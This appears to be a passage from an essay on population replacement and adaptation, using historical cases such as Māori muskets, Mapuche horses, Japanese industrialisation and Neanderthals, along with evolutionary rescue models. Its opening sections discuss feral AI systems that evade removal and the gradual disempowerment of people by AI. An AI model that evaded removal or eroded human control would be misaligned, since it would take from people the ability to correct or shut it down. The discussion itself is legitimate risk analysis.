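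If AI systems became feral, attempts to remove them could favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but admits that early humans were an exception when they drove several species of large animal to extinction. Hendrycks fears a newcomer much more intelligent than the resident, so early humans may be a closer comparison than typical parasites. Boudry answers that obedient AI systems would help people fight the feral ones, which assumes that people keep control of enough capable systems.

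Despite these differences, Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines it with measurable thresholds.

### Handing over control one step at a time

Some of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about the word "selfish". Obedient software that replaces a clerk can be selfish by Hendrycks's definition and fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's. A reader commenting on *AI and Evolution*, a forum post introducing Hendrycks's paper, similarly points out that parents who care for their children out of real concern also spread their own genes by doing so.

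The stronger reply to Boudry and Friederich is that people could lose control even if every AI system remained obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did the work, people would lose most of that income and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

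Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers or investments may decide faster and better than a rival that has people check every decision. Each step benefits the company that takes it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to be displaced by those who don't. Companies and individuals may also stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes people less competitive and the replacement more likely. The forecasts of Māori extinction could be self-fulfilling in a similar way.

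People might not notice their influence shrinking for some time, because they could be growing richer. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of an economy and grow by 1 per cent a year, while the economy as a whole grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years total wages are about a fifth higher but make up only about a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

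This argument avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection because it does not require blind selection or selfish AI. But it has its own replacement model, in which companies that delegate compete with companies that do not. If delegating companies grow 5 percentage points a year faster, their market share rises from 1 to 99 per cent in about 184 years under the constant-advantage equation. If they grow 50 points faster, it takes about 18 years. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate this difference in growth rates, which determines whether governments have time to respond.

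They do explain that a response might fail because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might restrain them. This influence makes rules harder to pass, but not necessarily impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for important work, those people would keep some bargaining power. Progress showed little sign of stopping by July 2026, when Müller and colleagues described AI capabilities as improving at an alarming rate.

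### Who sets the rate of copying

Boudry and Friederich can point to the people who decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw. Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues, see this as weak evidence of control if competition dictates those decisions. The factual question dividing them is who sets the rate at which AI systems multiply and are replaced, and whether competition leaves that party a real choice. A company has a real choice if it can hold back a profitable system and stay in business. If it would lose its customers to a less careful rival, it has that choice only when a rule binds both companies.

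## Whether the losing side can copy the advantage in time

The constant-advantage equation assumes that residents never learn what makes the newcomers' population grow faster. People under threat often do learn it, sometimes within a few years. Whether this prevents their replacement depends on how large the advantage is and how fast they close it. A small change to the equation shows how these two factors combine.

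### An advantage that fades

Whether or not the advantage is constant, the total rise in the log-odds of the newcomers' share is the sum of s over time:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + ∫ s(t) dt

Here p₀ is the starting share. *Fitness in time-dependent environments includes a geometric contribution* (2011) uses the same total, measured over a long period, to define a mutant's advantage when its environment keeps changing.

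If the residents copy steadily, so that the newcomers' advantage shrinks at a constant proportional rate δ, then s(t) = s₀e^(−δt). The advantage accumulated over t generations is (s₀/δ)(1 − e^(−δt)), which never exceeds s₀/δ. The newcomers may therefore remain well short of the 99 per cent share that they would eventually pass with any constant advantage.

In the table, the newcomers start at 1 per cent with an advantage of 0.05. A gap that halves every H generations closes at the rate δ = 0.693/H.

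| Time for the gap to halve | Total rise in log-odds (s₀/δ) | Newcomers' final share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 generations | 1.80 | 6% |
| 50 generations | 3.61 | 27% |
| 100 generations | 7.21 | 93% |

The newcomers end up in the majority if the gap takes more than about 64 generations to halve, and they pass 99 per cent if it takes more than about 127. Delay also increases their final share. If the residents halve the gap every 50 generations from the start, the newcomers finish with 27 per cent. If the residents wait until the newcomers reach 10 per cent, which takes 48 generations, and then close the gap at the same rate, the newcomers finish with 80 per cent.

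Sixty-four generations of 25 years last 1,600 years, but several peoples in recorded history have copied weapons within decades. If Neanderthals had halved modern humans' advantage of 0.05 every generation, the modern human share of the population would have risen from 1 per cent to 1.07 per cent and then stopped rising. A slight advantage can therefore cause a slow replacement only if the residents cannot copy it or do not realise that they should.

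The losing side has much less time to copy a large advantage. European settlers in New Zealand made up about 2 per cent of the population in 1840, and their growth advantage over the next two decades was about 0.20 a year. To keep their majority, Māori would have had to halve that advantage roughly every 13 years. Most of the advantage came from immigration, for which Māori had no equivalent.

Residents who close the gap do not regain the share they have already lost, and they can still lose the rest through chance or migration. If the newcomers have stalled at 27 per cent, they have a 27 per cent chance of eventually taking over through random drift. In the standard model, where each generation is a random draw from the one before, a population of 10,000 would take about 11,700 generations on average to lose one side or the other. Migration can work much faster. If newcomers from outside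 take one place in every hundred each generation, the residents fall from 73 per cent to 1 per cent in about 430 generations.

Chance also matters while the advantage is still changing. *Information encoded in gene-frequency trajectories* (2023) compares an advantage that doubles in a population of constant size with a closely matched case where the population size changes instead. The probability of fixation differs slightly between the two cases, so in a small population the total advantage does not fully determine the outcome.

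### Horses

The Mapuche of southern Chile began fighting Spanish invaders around 1550. One of their first war leaders, Lautaro, had been a servant and stableman to the conquistador Pedro de Valdivia, so he knew Spanish horses firsthand. Some Mapuche fighters carried firearms at the battle of Quiapo in 1558, which the Mapuche lost. In 1585 the war leader Nangoniel brought 150 horsemen to besiege the fort at Arauco, cut off its supplies and forced the Spaniards to leave.

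Thirteen years later, at Curalaba, 600 warriors killed the Spanish governor and all but two of the 50 Spaniards with him. The uprising that followed destroyed seven Spanish towns. Spain responded with a standing army of about 1,500 soldiers, paid for with silver from Potosí, and fighting on the frontier gradually gave way to diplomacy and trade. The Chilean state did not conquer the region until the second half of the nineteenth century.

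The Mapuche took about 35 years to build a cavalry, and they kept their independence for more than 250 years after that. Horses were only part of the reason, because Mapuche fighters had already halted the rapid Spanish advance in the 1550s, before they had cavalry.

Some Native peoples of the North American plains may have had horses before they met any Europeans. *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies* reports that horses of largely Iberian descent spread rapidly from the south. Larson (2023), in *Horses Came To American West By Early 1600s, Study Finds*, writes that this finding agrees with the oral histories of several Native nations and that the animals perhaps came through trading networks. Horses later became a basis of Comanche power on the southern plains, but they did not protect the Comanche from epidemics or the loss of the bison herds.

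The advantage of having horses is unusually easy to copy because horses breed. Unlike a people that captures guns, one that captures a few mares and a stallion can produce more itself and no longer depends on the newcomers for supplies.

### Muskets and the forts built against them

The first muskets in New Zealand gave their owners little benefit. Keane's *Musket wars* describes a battle in 1807 or 1808 in which Ngāti Whātua, with only traditional weapons, ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force that had muskets. Many of the guns for sale were old and of poor quality, and buyers lacked the powder to practise. In 1820 a musket still cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs.

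*Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) reports that European visitors estimated Ngāpuhi had about 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands. By 1826 a missionary reckoned that there were many thousands of guns there and around the River Thames. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika had brought back hundreds of guns from Sydney in 1821, and over the next four years he defeated tribes across the north of the North Island.

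Other tribes then armed themselves as musket prices fell. Potatoes, which Europeans had also introduced, helped them pay. Potatoes yielded more food per hectare than sweet potatoes, and women and slaves could grow them, whereas ritual required men to grow sweet potatoes. According to Te Papa's *War, migration, and change*, almost every tribe had muskets by about 1830, and uneasy truces followed. Ngāpuhi's lead had lasted little more than a decade when Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion in 1832.

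That was long enough to do great harm. Keane estimates that the wars killed around 20,000 people, which is consistent with Pool and Kukutai's figure of 700 deaths a year over three decades. Some tribes lost their land before they had enough guns to defend it, and the Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they stood in 1840. Tribes that caught up could hold what they had left, like residents in the equation, but catching up did not restore what they had lost.

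The muskets also helped individual tribes more than they helped Māori as a whole. Each tribe bought them for protection against its neighbours, and the wars between tribes emptied large areas of the country. Bentley argues that this opened the way for European settlers, who met little opposition until the 1860s.

Māori also redesigned their fortified villages, or pā, for musket warfare. An outer fence slowed charging attackers at close range while the defenders fired from a trench behind an inner fence. Later builders angled the walls so defenders could fire along them, and used bundles of green flax to deaden incoming shot. Māori invented these defences rather than copying them, and needed only local timber, earth and flax to build them.

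The design also worked against British troops. Keenan (2016), in *New Zealand Wars*, describes how Rāwiri Puhirake assembled 250 Māori at Gate Pā, near Tauranga, in April 1864. British artillery broke the front fence, but the defenders fired from hidden trenches and beat back two infantry assaults, killing 35 regular soldiers and wounding 75. Less than two months later, British troops surprised Māori at a new, unfinished fort at Te Ranga. More than 100 Māori died there, including Puhirake.

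### Dependence on powder and parts

Te Papa points out that a musket's owner also needed powder, lead and someone who could mend it. Bentley describes how Māori rebuilt broken muskets with parts from other guns, and how Hongi Hika made and fitted a wooden stock himself. The parts often fitted because most of the guns came from English makers who used similar mechanisms.

Metal parts were harder to replace. The missionary Samuel Marsden forbade the mission's blacksmiths to mend weapons. A former gunsmith who arrived as a missionary in 1824 refused to return to his old trade, and Hongi complained that he had wanted a good workman and already had too many priests. A good musket could last ten to twelve years, but it might last no more than three if its owner did not clean it regularly. Bentley says traders rarely sold Māori good guns before the 1830s because owners of bad ones would soon need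 replacements.

Māori did not develop a gunmaking industry, which Bentley attributes more to plentiful cheap imports than to a lack of skill. Gunmakers had emerged in parts of Asia and Africa where imports were unreliable. The trade that let Māori arm so quickly therefore also gave them little reason to learn to make guns.

Relying on bought ammunition became dangerous for Māori once their enemy was the government that controlled the supply and could refuse to authorise deliveries. The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *The Gunpowder Merchant* (1933) reproduces a letter from December 1860 in which the governor authorises a merchant to deliver 2,943 pounds of gunpowder, 500 boxes of percussion caps and 900 bags of shot to Māori buyers.

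By October 1863, with war under way in Waikato, Māori were making their own powder. But they were very short of percussion caps, the small charges that ignite it, according to the New Zealander's *Maori Percussion Caps!*. They improvised by packing match heads into brass boot eyelets, and the newspaper's staff watched a trial in which one eyelet fired three times. Māori also used marbles and wooden plugs as bullets. These substitutes were clever but a poor basis for a long war against an industrial power.

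Numbers were another limit, because a tribe could match British soldiers' guns but not the empire's supply of soldiers. Massey University Press' *Soldiers Scouts and Spies* reports that Māori and settler populations were about equal when the wars of the 1860s began. Yet at their peak the British and colonial forces had about 18,000 troops, against some 5,000 Māori opponents. Britain could send soldiers from overseas, and some Māori fought on the government's side.

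### Japan copies the industry

Japan went further and learned to make many of the things that gave Western countries their advantage. It faced foreign domination rather than replacement by settlers, but it also had to catch up before its opponents could exploit their lead. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open the following year. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses library catalogues, patents and trade records to study what followed.

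Language can slow copying. In one survey of libraries, 84 per cent of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, and Japanese had no words for many of the machines in them. Before Japan's first cotton-spinning mill opened in 1867, its planners had a book translated from English into Dutch because their technical adviser could read Dutch. He took 11 years from his appointment to establish the mill.

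To address this problem, the Japanese government set up an institute to produce English–Japanese dictionaries, the first of which appeared in 1862, and paid for translations on a large scale. At least 74 per cent of the technical translators Juhász and colleagues identified for 1870–1885 worked for the state. Japan had translated only 8 Western technical books by 1860, but 608 by 1900. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

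Manufactured goods rose from about 20 per cent of Japan's exports in 1883 to about 60 per cent in 1896. By 1910, Japan's modern textile mills produced nearly as much per unit of capital as Britain's.

The timing supports the idea that technical books mattered, since exports changed little in the first 15 years after the new Meiji government took power in 1868. Juhász and colleagues also compared how closely the wording of each industry's manuals matched British patents, as a measure of how much the industry could gain from British inventions. Japanese industries with more to gain grew faster, but only after the books became available. On average, regions without such books in their own languages showed no similar pattern. This makes general modernisation a less convincing explanation, although earlier investments in schools or transport may also have taken years to have an effect. Juhász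 and colleagues suggest that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary for industrialisation, but not that it was sufficient.

Japan also needed a state that could pay for this programme and carry it out. In 1871 the government abolished some 270 domains, each with its own military forces, according to *Japan’s Industrial Revolution*. It then invested in elementary and university education so that people could use the knowledge in the new books. A country can hardly build an industry without such measures, although it can still buy rifles.

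The Japanese effort took much longer than the Māori purchase of muskets. The surge in manufactured exports ended more than 40 years after the American warships arrived. Meanwhile, Japan kept buying what it could not yet make well, including the British-built battleships that defeated Russia's fleet in 1905.

### When the newcomer keeps improving

Ethiopia shows how much a country without an arms industry can gain from imported weapons. In 1868 a British expedition of 13,000 stormed Emperor Tewodros II's fortress at Magdala. It lost two men and killed about 700 of his. By 1896 Emperor Menelik II had acquired large numbers of modern rifles, some of them from Italy. At Adwa that year, his army of at least 73,000 defeated an Italian force of 14,500 to 18,000. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

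Menelik's army outnumbered the Italians by at least four to one, so its weapons could be worse than theirs as long as they were good enough for its numbers to matter. Māori in the 1860s were outnumbered and needed better weapons or defences just to compensate.

Over the next 40 years, Italy's weapons improved much faster than Ethiopia's. At Amba Aradam in 1936, about 70,000 Italian troops faced some 80,000 Ethiopians. The Italians had 280 field guns, 5,000 machine guns and 170 aircraft, while the Ethiopians had 18 field guns and 400 machine guns. The Italians suffered about 800 casualties and killed 6,000 Ethiopians. Italy then occupied the country for five years.

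The equation for a fading advantage assumes that copying eventually closes the gap, but the gap may never close if the newcomers keep improving. If their growth rate rises by g each generation and the residents adopt every improvement L generations later, the advantage stays at gL. With g at 0.001 and a delay of 50 generations, the advantage is a constant 0.05, and the newcomers still go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 184 generations despite the copying.

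Halving the residents' delay in copying the advantage only doubles the time replacement takes. To stop replacement, they must keep shortening the delay or make improvements of their own, and a shrinking population may find both difficult. In the model by Gilpin and colleagues, small groups lose skills faster than they can replace them, so the residents' decline can prevent them from catching up.

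### Hunter-gatherers who did not become farmers

Ancient DNA can help archaeologists distinguish the spread of a technique from the spread of the people who used it. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* cites genomic work on a prominent example, the eastern Baltic, as evidence that hunter-gatherers there adopted farming with little genetic input from farmers.

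Other evidence suggests that foragers in the eastern Baltic adopted pottery but not farming. *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* reports that the Neolithic there, a period that usually began with farming elsewhere, did not involve agriculture. People continued to live mainly by foraging and did not mix with European farmers until around 3000 BCE. Herding and farming then arrived with migrants whose ancestors came from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "Neolithic", which can refer to pottery in one region and farming in another.

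Foragers in the southeastern Baltic had good reason not to copy the farmers. *Diet, cuisine and consumption practices of the first farmers* points out that the region was much less suitable for crops and livestock than areas to the south, and had plenty of fish, game and wild plants. Domestic animals appeared there between about 2900 and 2400 BCE, but people did not grow crops until around 1300 BCE.

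*Parallel worlds and mixed economies* reports that foragers in the northeastern Baltic lived for almost a thousand years alongside groups that farmed at least partly, and showed no sign of farming themselves. The foragers probably lasted so long because farming gave the newcomers little advantage in that environment, so the foragers had less to copy.

Foragers farther west may have acquired a farm product without learning to produce it. *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe* reports that people in Denmark and northern Germany probably obtained dairy products by exchange with neighbouring farmers before they had livestock. Like Māori with muskets, they could use what the newcomers made but still depended on them for more.

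### Whether Neanderthals imitated modern humans

The case that Neanderthals copied modern humans depends largely on the Châtelperronian, a style of toolmaking found in France and northern Spain between about 44,000 and 39,000 years ago. Some of its sites contain ornaments and bone tools of a kind archaeologists once associated only with modern humans. *Neandertal Demise* sets out three possible explanations: Neanderthals invented these objects, they learned to make them from modern humans, or modern human objects became mixed with Neanderthal remains in the ground.

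In 2011, *The Reality of Neandertal Symbolic Behavior at the Grotte du Renne* argued that Neanderthals had made the ornaments in a cave at Arcy-sur-Cure in France. One of its reasons was that the first evidence of modern humans in Europe came many thousands of years after the Châtelperronian began, too late for Neanderthals to have copied it from neighbours there. But the genomes from Czechia and Bulgaria show that modern humans were in Europe about 45,000 years ago, early enough for Neanderthals to have copied them.

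It has also become less clear that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian. The other main evidence was a Neanderthal skeleton from Saint-Césaire, in southwestern France. In 2018, *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire* concluded that archaeologists could not reliably link it to the Châtelperronian tools at the site. In 2023, *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection* identified a modern human bone among the remains from the Grotte du Renne. The Neanderthal bones in those layers are therefore weaker evidence that Neanderthals made the tools, though the modern human bone does not prove that modern humans made everything there.

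Even clear evidence that Neanderthals imitated modern humans would not show that they had closed the gap that mattered. The dates in *Neandertal Demise* suggest that the Châtelperronian at the Grotte du Renne lasted 3,200 to 4,400 years, or about 130 to 175 generations. If Neanderthals had halved modern humans' initial advantage of 0.05 every 50 generations, modern humans who started at 1 per cent of the population would still have made up less than a quarter of it by the end of that period.

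The Neanderthals disappeared, so any copying they did was either too slow or aimed at the wrong thing, unless immigration or some other cause made copying irrelevant. Someone can learn to make a pendant by studying one, but it would be much harder to notice that the neighbours' children survived slightly more often, and harder still to work out why.

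## When a declining population adapts fast enough to survive

Residents can catch up with the newcomers' advantage without understanding it. If some of them inherit a trait that suits the new conditions, they leave more children than the others and the trait spreads. When this happens fast enough to save a population that would otherwise have died out, biologists call it evolutionary rescue.

### The race between decline and adaptation

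In *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995) compared two times to judge whether adaptation could rescue a declining population. The first is how long the population takes to become so small, perhaps 100 individuals, that bad luck could drive it extinct. The second is how long natural selection takes to produce a population whose average member can replace itself. If the population becomes dangerously small first, it will probably die out.

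Suppose 10,000 residents are declining by 1 per cent a generation, but one of them carries a variant whose carriers increase by 2 per cent a generation. The variant's advantage over the original type is 0.03 per generation, so its share follows the constant-advantage equation. The total population stops falling after about 284 generations, when a third of the population carries the variant and about 880 individuals are alive. If the original type instead declines by 10 per cent a generation and carriers still increase by 2 per cent, the total stops falling after 90 generations, when only about seven individuals are alive.

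The total population follows a U-shaped curve over time because the original types decline while the carriers multiply. The example leaves out chance, however, and most single carriers leave no lasting descendants. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, point out that the surviving lineages tend to be those that grew unusually fast at the start. At a growth rate of 2 per cent, these lineages grow as if they had begun with 25 carriers. A rescued population in the first example therefore starts to recover sooner on average, after about 177 generations, and from a higher minimum of about 2,600.

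Even this pace would be slow for people. At 25 years per generation, 177 generations would take about 4,400 years, almost as long as the period between modern humans' arrival in Europe and the last reliably dated Neanderthal site.

### The chance of rescue by a new mutation

The genetic variant that would save a population may not exist when the decline begins. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated the chance that a new mutation appears in time. They assumed that conditions worsen suddenly and then stay the same, and that a change in one gene is enough to save the population.

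If the population starts at N₀ and shrinks by a fraction r each generation, it has N₀(1 − r)ᵗ members after t generations. Let u be the probability that an individual carries a new rescuing mutation. The expected number of these mutations in generation t is then N₀u(1 − r)ᵗ, and adding up all the generations gives N₀u/r. By Haldane's rule, each mutation founds a lasting lineage with a probability of about 2g, where g is the growth rate of the adapted type. The expected number of successful mutations is therefore 2N₀ug/r, and the probability of at least one is

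P ≈ 1 − exp(−2N₀ug/r)

With N₀ = 10,000, u = 0.00001 and g = 0.02, about ten rescuing mutations are expected if the population declines by 1 per cent a generation. Each has a 4 per cent chance of lasting, so the population has about a 33 per cent chance of rescue. If it declines by 10 per cent a generation, only about one such mutation is expected, and the chance of rescue falls to 4 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of rescue, the population would have to start at about 75,000 with a 1 per cent decline and 750,000 with a 10 per cent decline.

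This comparison overstates the chance of rescue for the population that declines faster, because it keeps g the same. In the paper, g is the mutation's advantage over the original type minus the rate of decline, so faster decline reduces it. A mutation with an advantage of 0.03 has a growth rate of 0.02 when the original type declines by 0.01 per generation, but only 0.01 when it declines by 0.02. This doubling of the rate of decline lowers the chance of rescue from 33 per cent to less than 10, and at a decline of 0.03 or more the mutation cannot save the population.

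Most rescuing mutations arise early in the decline, because a larger population produces more mutations. Half appear before the population has halved, and 90% appear before it has fallen by 90%. In Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien's *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* (2017), new mutations did little to delay extinction when rescue failed.

For animals with two copies of each gene, the formula uses 4 instead of 2. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) puts the mutation rate of plants and animals at roughly one in 100 million per DNA position per generation. If 10,000 Neanderthals had been declining by 1 per cent a generation and a change at one position could have saved them, their chance of rescue would have been about 0.08 per cent. Raising that chance to one in three would have required about 500 positions where a change offered the same benefit.

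The formula does not cover adaptation through small changes in many genes, which is probably more relevant to people. Orr and Unckless note that Gomulkiewicz and Holt also found this kind of rescue difficult when a population is modest in size and its environment changes abruptly. Wahl and Campos (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, found that rescue is always less likely, on average, when only a limited set of mutations is possible.

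### Variants already in the population

A population that already contains the right variant does not have to wait for a mutation. Each copy has the same 2g chance of founding a lasting lineage, so ten copies among the 10,000 residents add 0.4 to the expected number of successes. This raises the chance of rescue from 33 to 55 per cent when the population declines by 1 per cent a generation, and from 4 to 36 per cent when it declines by 10 per cent. Existing variants therefore matter most in a fast decline, which leaves little time for new ones to arise. Orr and Unckless show that existing variants contribute more than new mutations whenever their starting share exceeds u/r.

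How common such a variant is depends on its effect before conditions changed. If it was harmful, selection will have kept it rare. In one of Orr and Unckless's examples, a population of 10,000 has a 3.9 per cent chance of rescue from new mutations alone. The chance of rescue from existing variants is 2.2 per cent if they used to be harmful and 10.5 per cent if they used to have no effect.

A larger population is usually safer, but *Surviving environmental change* combines this model with one of genetic drift and finds that increasing a population's size can increase its risk of extinction. Chance can make a slightly harmful variant common in a small population, whereas selection removes it more reliably from a large one. If conditions then change so that survival depends on that variant, the large population may have too few copies of it.

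### Rescue in yeast and bacteria

With microbes, biologists can repeatedly observe whether a declining population adapts in time to survive. Bell and Gonzalez (2009) exposed hundreds of yeast populations to salt concentrations that normally kill yeast. They varied the populations' size and estimated how common resistant cells were. Some populations recovered within 25 generations, but only those that had started above a clear threshold size. A population had to be large enough to contain resistant cells and to avoid dying out by chance before those cells multiplied. If one cell in a million is resistant, for example, a population of 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a population of three million has a 95 per cent chance.

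Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, tested the effects of genetic diversity and population size separately. To test diversity, they grew eight populations of the bacterium for about 100 generations and mixed them. They started some populations from this mixture and others from single cells from it, then exposed them to streptomycin at 50, 100 or 200 micrograms per millilitre. After 53 hours, 60 to 80 per cent of the diverse populations had survived at each dose, but only 40 per cent of those from single cells. Nearly all the survivors were resistant to the drug, and nearly all the populations that died out had still been sensitive to it when last sampled.

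For the second test, the researchers grew bacteria in wells of either 0.2 or 1.5 millilitres and exposed them to four doses of the antibiotic. After 86 hours, 25 of the 48 large populations had survived, compared with 3 of the 47 small ones. The large populations were about 7.5 times the size of the small ones. If the true survival rate for small populations was 6.4 per cent, the formula predicts 39 per cent for large ones. The observed rate was somewhat higher, at 52 per cent, but the prediction is based on only three surviving small populations, so the difference doesn't mean much.

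Ramsayer and colleagues could also detect a rescue before numbers began to rise. Populations that later recovered were already declining more slowly than those that died out, and resistant cells were more common in populations whose decline had slowed.

These results support the theory, but they also show how large a population may have to be to adapt in time. The "small" populations contained at least 400 million cells each, and 94 per cent of these populations died out.

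### Rabbits and myxoma virus

Clear cases of rescue in the wild are rare, according to Alexander and colleagues, partly because it is hard to prove that a change in wild animals is genetic. Australia's rabbits are one of the best documented cases of rapid adaptation to a deadly threat. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus to control them, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected.

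Ian Marshall and Frank Fenner tested whether the survivors' descendants had become more resistant. During the 1950s, near Lake Urana in New South Wales, they caught young rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with a standard strain. At first about 90 per cent died, but after the population had been through seven epidemics, only about a quarter did. Since the strain was the same and the rabbits had no immunity from earlier infection, the improvement was almost certainly inherited.

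In *Parallel adaptation of rabbit populations to myxoma virus* (2019), Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of rabbits collected before the epidemics with that of modern rabbits in Australia, Britain and France. Many of the same variants had become more common in all three countries. The most likely explanation is that the rabbits' shared ancestors already carried them, so selection could act without new mutations.

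The rabbits also benefited because less deadly strains of the virus became the most common within a few years. These strains spread more because a rabbit that survives longer gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on. Both the rabbits and the virus had changed, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to genetic resistance, or whether the rabbits would have died out without it.

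They numbered in the hundreds of millions and can breed when only a few months old, advantages that few threatened animals share. Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater (2024), in *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution*, say that others have attributed the scarcity of examples of evolutionary rescue among long-lived vertebrates to their long generations. They add that the threat itself can change generation length. In their model, generations become shorter and adaptation faster if the threat mainly kills adults while crowding mainly limits births. If the threat mainly reduces births and crowding mainly kills adults, adaptation slows.

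### Crowding and inbreeding

The basic formula assumes that individuals do not compete for food or space. In *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues (2023) simulated populations of 20 or 100 in which crowding reduced the number of offspring. A sudden change in conditions cut the average to about 0.65 offspring per individual before any effect of crowding. By their equation, crowding lowers this to about 0.46 in a population of 100, but only to 0.61 in a population of 20. Crowding made extinction more likely overall, and it most harmed the larger populations, which had seemed fairly safe in earlier models.

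Crowding can also help a population survive. As Wahl and Campos note, the decline of the original type leaves less competition for the mutants that might replace it. A crowded population still has a worse chance than one with unlimited food, so whether crowding helps or harms depends on the comparison.

Small populations face a further problem, which conservation biologists call an extinction vortex. Relatives mate with each other more often and chance removes useful variants, so survival and births fall and the population shrinks further. Even mild inbreeding can considerably reduce the chance of rescue, because it speeds up the decline and slows the growth of the adapted type. In the earlier example, lowering everyone's growth rate by one percentage point would reduce the chance from 33 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Inbreeding could therefore have made it harder for Neanderthals to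 adapt, although inbreeding alone did not wipe out most of Vaesen and colleagues' simulated populations.

A shortage of beneficial mutations may matter more in the long run than the build-up of harmful ones. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, compared the two effects in populations close to the smallest size that can persist. They call the shortage "mutational drought". Protecting a small population from inbreeding would not fix it, because only a larger population produces more mutations.

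### Why a competitor is harder to survive than a change in climate

Residents who survive a worse climate may have more food because others have died, but when a competitor causes the deaths, it can take that food.

Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, a competitor with a 10 per cent edge can eliminate a population that would survive losing more than half its food. For example, a valley might support 1,000 residents, whose numbers grow by 10 per cent a generation when they have plenty of room. If a change in climate cuts the food supply by 60 per cent, the population falls to 400 and then stops falling. If the climate stays the same, but newcomers arrive who eat the same food and use it well enough for the valley to support 1,100 of them, the residents die out. Once the newcomers have filled the valley, the residents shrink by 1 per cent a generation, however few remain.

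Some changes in climate are so severe that residents cannot replace themselves even with unlimited room. Rescue models usually cover changes this severe. Milder changes leave a smaller population that has time to adapt.

Residents facing a competitor may have the best chance of surviving if they come to need different resources. In the valley, they would survive if each newcomer took up less than about 0.91 of a resident's place instead of a whole one. Selection favours this difference because residents who use food the newcomers leave alone have more offspring. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, medium ground finches evolved smaller beaks after a drought in the early 2000s, when a larger species had eaten most of the big seeds.

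Osmond and de Mazancourt (2013), in *How Competition Affects Evolutionary Rescue*, modelled a related case in which a species must adapt to a new environment while competing with others. Competition reduces the species' numbers and therefore its supply of useful mutations. But competition can also select for the traits that the new environment requires, and it helps the species overall only if this effect outweighs the loss of numbers. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of the theory, describes this effect as pushing the species towards its new optimum, and adds that competitors can also hold it back by occupying the niche it might have moved into.

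Experiments have found that competition can slow adaptation but doesn't always prevent it. In *Biotic interactions govern genetic adaptation to toxicants*, competition from another species slowed genetic adaptation to a pesticide. In *Rapid adaptation accelerates competitive suppression in a parasite community*, a heat-sensitive bacterial virus adapted to heat despite a heat-tolerant competitor. It adapted only at high density, as rescue theory would suggest, though sparse viruses may have failed for other reasons. In both experiments the stress came from outside, so neither tests the harder case in which the competitor itself is the threat.

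A competitor can also evolve. Suppose that the residents' rescuing variant starts with a growth rate of 2 per cent, but that the newcomers keep adapting, which lowers that rate by 0.01 percentage points each generation. The variant stops spreading after 200 generations, when a single original carrier would have about seven descendants on average, compared with 55 if the newcomers had not changed. The newcomers also gain an advantage in mutations as they multiply, because if mutation rates are equal, a population ten times as large produces ten times as many.

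The virus that infected the rabbits also evolved, but selection made it milder because it needed living rabbits to spread. Newcomers who compete for land and food gain nothing from keeping residents alive, unless they also depend on the residents for something such as labour or trade.

### Learning is faster, but numbers still matter

Biologists reserve the term "evolutionary rescue" for genetic change, but people can also survive by changing their behavior. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, consider how individual flexibility and genetic change together determine how fast an environment can change before a population dies out. If individuals can adjust to half of a change within their lifetimes, genetic adaptation has to cover only the other half.

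Learning is not limited by generation time because a practice does not have to pass from parent to child. Suppose one person in 10,000 knows how to deal with a threat, and everyone who knows teaches one more person every two years while most people still don't know. By the constant-advantage equation, half the population knows after about 18 years. A gene that started equally rare, with an advantage of 0.03 per generation, would take about 7,700 years to become that common.

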